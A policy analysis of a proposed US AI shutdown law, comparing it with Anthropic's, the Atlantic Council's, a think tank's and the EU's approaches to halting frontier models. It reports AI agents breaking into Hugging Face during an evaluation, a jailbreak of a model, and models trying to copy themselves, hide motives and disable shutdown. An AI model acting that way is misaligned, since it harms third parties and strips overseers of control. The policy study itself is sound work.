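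The bill isn't law and was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January. Otherwise, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu should be well placed to do so, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. His office has published a draft dated 13 July, which has the same thresholds, deadlines and maximum fines as Broadband Breakfast's summary of the introduced bill.

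### Who must keep a switch

The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, priced at American cloud rates. A company is covered if it runs such a system (or a product that incorporates one), offers it to others through a hosted or similar service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would have to update these definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

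The revenue test may miss new models. The U.S. House draft counts revenue "from such technology", and if that phrase means a single model, a new model would have no revenue from the previous year. Fable was three days old when Lutnick's letter arrived and had no revenue in 2025. CISA could fix this by counting revenue from all of a developer's large models.

Covered companies would have to be able to shut a system down completely or cut off particular accounts. In writing the detailed rules, CISA would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. But the draft doesn't require companies to test these controls regularly. The department would verify by audit or inspection that they had worked, but only after ordering a halt, so a fault might not be discovered until the controls were needed. CISA could fix this by requiring an annual drill.

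The draft also has no exception for copies that a developer has delivered to the military. Read literally, it might require Anthropic to build a shutdown switch for the Claude models on the Pentagon's systems, and the Pentagon doesn't want Anthropic to have one.

### The four covered incidents

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a halt only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

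- Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- Conduct by the system that its developer or operator didn't intend, and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- Concealment by the system of a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Examples include altering its own safety restrictions without permission and gaining access to its own weights.

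None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing".

Under the draft, accidental harm has to be very serious before the government can act, but loss of control doesn't require any harm. One of its examples is a system that behaves contrary to instructions in a "high-stakes context", which could describe an AI agent that ignores a limit while handling a company's payments. The definition of the first kind of incident doesn't specify who has to interfere, so an employee who blocked a lawful shutdown might create a covered incident even if the model had behaved perfectly.

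This part of the bill leaves much to the developer's judgment. Two of the four definitions depend on what the developer or operator intended, which the developer usually knows best. The developer must report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, so it must first decide whether the behaviour was an incident or an ordinary bug. CISA could issue subpoenas and investigate, but it would often learn of an incident only from the company's report.

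### The order and the appeal

Before ordering a halt, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The action ordered would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Lieu (2026) describes a stricter rule in an opinion article, *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, promising that the government would "restrict first, shut down only when nothing less will do". The draft does not require this sequence, so a Secretary who thought a full shutdown proportionate could order one without trying restrictions first.

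The draft also doesn't require the Secretary to give the company a written order, reasons or evidence. It doesn't state how certain the Secretary has to be that an incident occurred. The Secretary would have to send Congress a report explaining the determination, but the draft sets no deadline for it. A developer could check very little beyond whether the order came from the right official and named a covered incident, which is less than a platform can check from the EU's standard form for removing a single terrorist post.

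After receiving the order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. Users would learn from the notice that the government had ordered the outage, and preserving the weights would allow a mistaken halt to be reversed.

The company would have 48 hours to petition for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. This would stop officials from delaying an answer indefinitely, but it would also let them keep a model offline for a week without responding to the company's evidence.

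Emergency wiretap law gives the government 48 hours to go to a judge. The Kill Switch Act instead puts the deadline on the company, which has to apply to the official who has just ruled against it. If the company does nothing, the halt continues indefinitely.

The company could also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order within 60 days. The draft doesn't appear to require the company to petition the Secretary first. Court review under the Kill Switch Act would be a large improvement on the situation in June, because export control law exempts orders such as Lutnick's from the usual grounds of judicial review and the Act has no such exemption. The court could presumably also suspend the order while it considered the case, as appeals courts ordinarily can with agency decisions. But the same court ruled for the Pentagon against Anthropic in September,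 and its judges may also defer to Homeland Security.

A company that failed to keep a working switch could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. Before imposing a fine, Homeland Security would have to hold a hearing if the company wanted one, and consider whether the company had acted in good faith. A company that refused a plainly unlawful order could defend its refusal at the hearing, but the draft has no exception for such orders, so the company would depend on the Secretary or a court agreeing with it.

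A company that defied an order for 18 days could be fined up to $360 million, or $20 million a day. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in more than that each day, so for the largest developers the fine could be smaller than the revenue they would lose by obeying. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry such a company more than the fine. Unlike export control law, the draft does not provide for prison sentences.

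The developer would have almost no say in whether to comply, but would keep considerable influence over what the government learns beforehand. It might also have some choice of method, because the Secretary may order a company "to take action proportionate to" the incident. That wording would allow an order that specifies the danger and lets the company choose the technical response.

### The bill and the two events behind it

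Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. In their announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), they describe the bill as addressing both that incident and the June order against Anthropic, but it isn't clear that it covers either.

Amazon's jailbreak of Fable doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident. Nobody died, and nobody reported $100 million in damage. Fable didn't resist a shutdown or hide anything from a monitor. It did what its user asked after the user got around its restrictions. The government could argue that a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer didn't intend, but a flaw in a model's safeguards isn't the same as a loss of control. Amazon's researchers were also deliberately looking for weaknesses, which sounds a lot like red-teaming.

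The sponsors' announcement refers to future cases in which a model "has insufficient guardrails" and to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". But the draft gives the Secretary power to act only after an incident has occurred, so a model with weak safeguards could stay online until something went wrong.

The Hugging Face incident fits better, since AI agents broke into another company's systems. But Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that OpenAI said the incident arose in "an internal evaluation" of how well its models could hack. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties, while one of the models involved was unreleased.

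The first problem has a reasonable answer. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that had reached the open internet were no longer in one. But the draft doesn't define "other structured testing", and the agents were still trying to pass the test. That aim creates another difficulty, because the draft defines loss of control by the system's goal. Lieu wrote of the OpenAI model that "it was just trying to finish its homework". If so, it was pursuing a goal its developer had set, by means that no one at OpenAI would have approved.

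The exclusion is sensible because developers provoke dangerous behaviour in tests so that they can correct it, and they might test less if every bad result could lead to a government order. Congress could keep that protection and still cover the Hugging Face incident by ending the exclusion as soon as a test affects anyone who hasn't agreed to take part. It could also define loss of control by what a system does without permission, whatever the system's goal.

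Even then, an order would have done little good in July, because Hugging Face ended the intrusion before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. A duty to report such an event within hours would probably have been more useful than a power to halt the model, but the bill allows 15 days for reporting.

### Proposals that put the burden on the government

Two days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had proposed a different arrangement in its Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026). The rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would then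 publish a review of each developer's conclusions.

Under one option, a government agency could act only if the developer had not published its tests, if the developer's evaluator was unqualified, biased or short of time, or if the developer (in its risk assessment) or the evaluator found that a model still posed a significant risk of catastrophe with its safeguards in place. The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models or, "in extreme cases", restrictions on a model already in use.

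Anthropic offers several ways to limit this power and invites legislators to combine them. One would stop the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Another would require it to win in court before imposing any remedy. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could impose a temporary remedy, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A model halted this way would return to service if officials did nothing further, whereas under the Kill Switch Act it would stay off.

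In his accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares this to the regulation of aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before they carry passengers. He leaves open whether public testers or government-authorised private ones should run the tests. He also thinks AI may eventually resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft, in which case governments would need harsher measures.

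OpenAI had published its own governance proposal eight days earlier. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the evaluator in that proposal could not block a model's release, and most of what the scheme needs to work doesn't exist yet. Anthropic acknowledges that its own plan has the same weakness, since there aren't enough qualified evaluators.

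Limiting discretion this way would also prevent the regulator from acting on secret intelligence until an evaluator had confirmed the danger. A law could address this problem by letting a judge examine the intelligence during a temporary halt.

The Atlantic Council's proposal would require the executive branch to produce a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending public access to a model. The executive branch would have to send the finding to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would assess the danger, and the Bureau of Industry and Security could restrict a model only on the center's written finding. The proposal would also require public criteria for distinguishing a national emergency from a flaw that a company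 can patch.

The requirement of ongoing harm is too strict for the most serious cases. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, officials would want to stop it before anyone was hurt. A better standard would let them show either present harm or strong evidence of serious future danger. The proposal is more careful about the risk that companies will stop telling the government about flaws if these reports can get their products halted. It recommends review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer.

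Maldonado, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, would have officials seek a repair before ordering a halt. They would describe the flaw to the developer in confidence and set a deadline for patching its safeguards and verifying the result. They would escalate only if that failed, starting with extra filters or limiting access to vetted customers. The developer would get written notice, a chance to respond and an appeal. A credible risk of catastrophe would justify moving faster.

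Software companies and security researchers already handle ordinary vulnerabilities in much this way. Maldonado would also require the government to show, before restricting an American hosted model, that the same capability wasn't already available in an open-weight or foreign system. This test would have avoided a pointless halt if Anthropic's comparison with other models was right. But the comparison could take days. A model may also make an existing capability much cheaper or easier to use, and a rule based only on whether the capability exists elsewhere would miss this.

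### The EU's powers

The European Union can already withdraw general-purpose AI models. Developers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026 (European Commission). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply (Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*). The Digital Omnibus on AI changed some of the act's deadlines in July 2026 (EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*, 2026). But the powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, and they apply to any company offering such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based (The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

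Article 93, in the text published by the European Commission, sets two standards. The Commission may request measures to reduce a danger if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model doesn't repeat that condition and requires only that the Commission find the step "necessary and appropriate". It seems odd to set a looser condition for the harshest remedy.

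In practice, the Commission seems likely to move slowly. Its AI Office may open a structured dialogue before requesting a measure, and if the developer offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding, according to Lawfare. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the office prefers to begin with technical discussions and use its formal powers if these fail. This procedure suits a lasting flaw much better than an attack already under way. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

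### The proposals side by side

Several entries below are blank in the proposals themselves, which are mostly short outlines and not finished laws.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic | Atlantic Council | Maldonado | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four incidents has occurred | Failed evaluation duties or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Broad, ongoing harm | Failed repair, or credible risk of catastrophe | Breach of duties or systemic risk |
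| Evidence | No stated standard | Developer's and evaluator's reports | Written finding | Proof that the capability isn't available elsewhere | Commission's evaluation, at least for mitigation |
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Agency, or a court at its request | Commerce Department, on its testers' finding | Regulators, not named | European Commission |
| Notice | To users, after the order | Not specified | Published notice period; Congress told in 48 hours | Written notice and time to repair | Optional dialogue first |
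| Stay | Petition doesn't suspend the order | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not automatic; EU courts can grant one |
| Expiry | None | Temporary remedies lapse unless a court upholds them | 30 days, renewable with new evidence | Not specified | None specified |
| Review | Secretary within five days; D.C. Circuit | Expedited court review | Appeal, details open | Appeal, details open | EU courts |
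| Penalty | Up to $20 million a day | Fines that rise with global revenue | Not specified | Not specified | Up to 3% of global turnover |
| Immunity for obeying | None | None | None specified | None specified | None specified |

The omission in the last row is serious. Wiretap law protects a telephone company that acts on a valid order, but a developer that obeyed one of these orders might still face claims from customers who lost a service they had paid for. Anthropic's framework states that following the federal rules should not shield a developer from liability under state law. That makes sense when a dangerous model does harm, but much less sense when customers lose service because the government ordered the model off. Congress could protect a developer that acts on a written order and limit that protection to the halt the order required.

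### June 2026 under each proposal

Under the Kill Switch Act, Homeland Security probably couldn't have ordered the halt. If the Secretary had stretched the definition of loss of control and issued the order anyway at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic would have had until Sunday evening to petition, and the Secretary would have had to answer by Friday 19 June. Anthropic could also have asked the D.C. Circuit for a stay that weekend. The company might therefore have had a refusal to challenge 11 days before the government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, with the ordinary rules of judicial review in its favor.

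Under Anthropic's framework, officials would have needed an evaluator's finding. Amazon couldn't have supplied it because it has a financial interest in Anthropic, which disqualifies an evaluator. The government's testers had reportedly found Fable's safeguards strong. The agency could therefore have acted only by persuading a court that a catastrophe was imminent, or by imposing a temporary halt and defending it in court. Anthropic would very likely have won under the rules it had written. That is a reason to examine the rules closely, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

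The Atlantic Council's rules would probably have prevented the order as well, since nobody had identified any harm from the jailbreak. If officials had produced a finding anyway, the committees would have received it by Sunday evening. In reality, four members of the House were still asking for the evidence on 18 June. The 30-day limit would have ended the order on 12 July, well after Fable came back, so it wouldn't have shortened the outage by itself. It might still have changed the negotiations, because Anthropic would have known that the government needed new evidence to extend the order. A seven-day limit would have made a more obvious difference.

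Maldonado's procedure would have kept Fable online while Anthropic repaired it. Anthropic announced its new classifier 18 days after the order, so a repair window might need to be roughly that long. Officials would have had to act faster if they had credible evidence of a catastrophic risk, and they appear to have believed they had such evidence.

The EU's powers weren't yet in force in June. If they had been, the Commission could have requested changes or restricted Fable within the EU, but it would probably have begun with a discussion.

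All of these results assume that officials would have used the new procedure. The Kill Switch Act doesn't change export control law, so a future Commerce Secretary could send another letter like Lutnick's and avoid the consultation, the report to Congress and the five-day deadline. The Atlantic Council's plan would partly prevent this by making the Bureau of Industry and Security wait for a written finding. A shutdown law that doesn't restrict the older power would mostly help companies that officials chose to halt under the new one.

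### Objections and replies

The bluntest objection to the Kill Switch Act comes from the political right. Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, warns in the headline that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". That is an exaggeration, since the Secretary has to identify an incident and can be taken to court. But the Act sets no standard of evidence and defines loss of control loosely, so a Secretary could find a pretext fairly easily.

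The bill also raises a free speech concern because companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the service's own terms. The draft requires only the ability to suspend accounts, and an order would still have to follow a covered incident and be proportionate to it. Even so, governments often invoke public safety when they cut off the internet to silence people. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting suspensions to users connected with the incident and by forbidding orders based on the opinions a user or a model expresses.

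Businesses worry that a model they depend on could disappear overnight. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern a few days after the bill appeared. Maldonado thinks careful buyers will now pay for backups and split their work among several suppliers. Supporters reply that a reliable switch will make customers more willing to use AI. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast", said Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that backs the bill. The comparison works for a switch that the developer controls. In June, though, customers had more reason to worry about when the government would use its power, and the bill's loose definitions would leave much of that uncertainty in place.

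Lieu disputes the view that the government already has enough power. He calls the June order "a blunt trade instrument" and rightly argues that an emergency is the wrong time to invent a procedure. He also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability, but the figure doesn't show how many would let the Secretary of Homeland Security decide when to use it.

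Some developers might prefer one federal rule to many state ones. Lieu has asked the industry whether it wants "50 states to do it", according to Broadband Breakfast. But his draft has no clause overriding state law, so a state that had passed its own statute could still order a developer to halt a system. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from adding certain duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but its sponsors are considering a version that would allow stricter state laws.

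Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The framework's thresholds exempt most smaller companies, which weakens the charge, but a company just above them would still find the testing much harder to afford than Anthropic would.

Safety groups mostly support the Kill Switch Act but don't think it is enough. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called it "a great step in the right direction" and said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. A harder problem is that a switch may not work on the system that most needs to be stopped. Semafor noted that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable shutdown mechanisms. Some of this behaviour would count as a covered incident under the bill, which would give the government a reason to issue an order, but carrying it out would depend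 on engineering and on testing the switch beforehand.

### Copies and systems beyond the law's reach

The Kill Switch Act applies mainly to companies that offer a model as a service. It probably doesn't cover a developer that only publishes a model's weights, although CISA would have to consider how companies release weights when it updates the definitions. The Act might cover a large American firm that hosts somebody else's open-weight model, but only for that firm's own service.

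In an August interview, Lieu argued for passing the bill quickly by pointing out that advanced hosted models with closed weights were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). That is a fair reason to begin with closed-weight models, but open-weight models with similar abilities may be less than a year behind.

A shutdown order would also be hard to enforce against foreign companies. The draft allows Homeland Security to investigate abroad where other law permits, but a Chinese developer with no American staff or servers could ignore an order, much as DeepSeek kept its website open to Italians. The United States could block the site or impose sanctions. The EU would face the same obstacle, even though its powers formally cover foreign developers.

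A developer may be unable to shut down a system that has escaped its control, even if the company is American and wants to obey the order. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (the summary of its framework, not Amodei's essay of the same title) lists infrastructure for containing or shutting down such systems as a promising research direction, but says this work is much less developed than defences against biological and cyber attacks.
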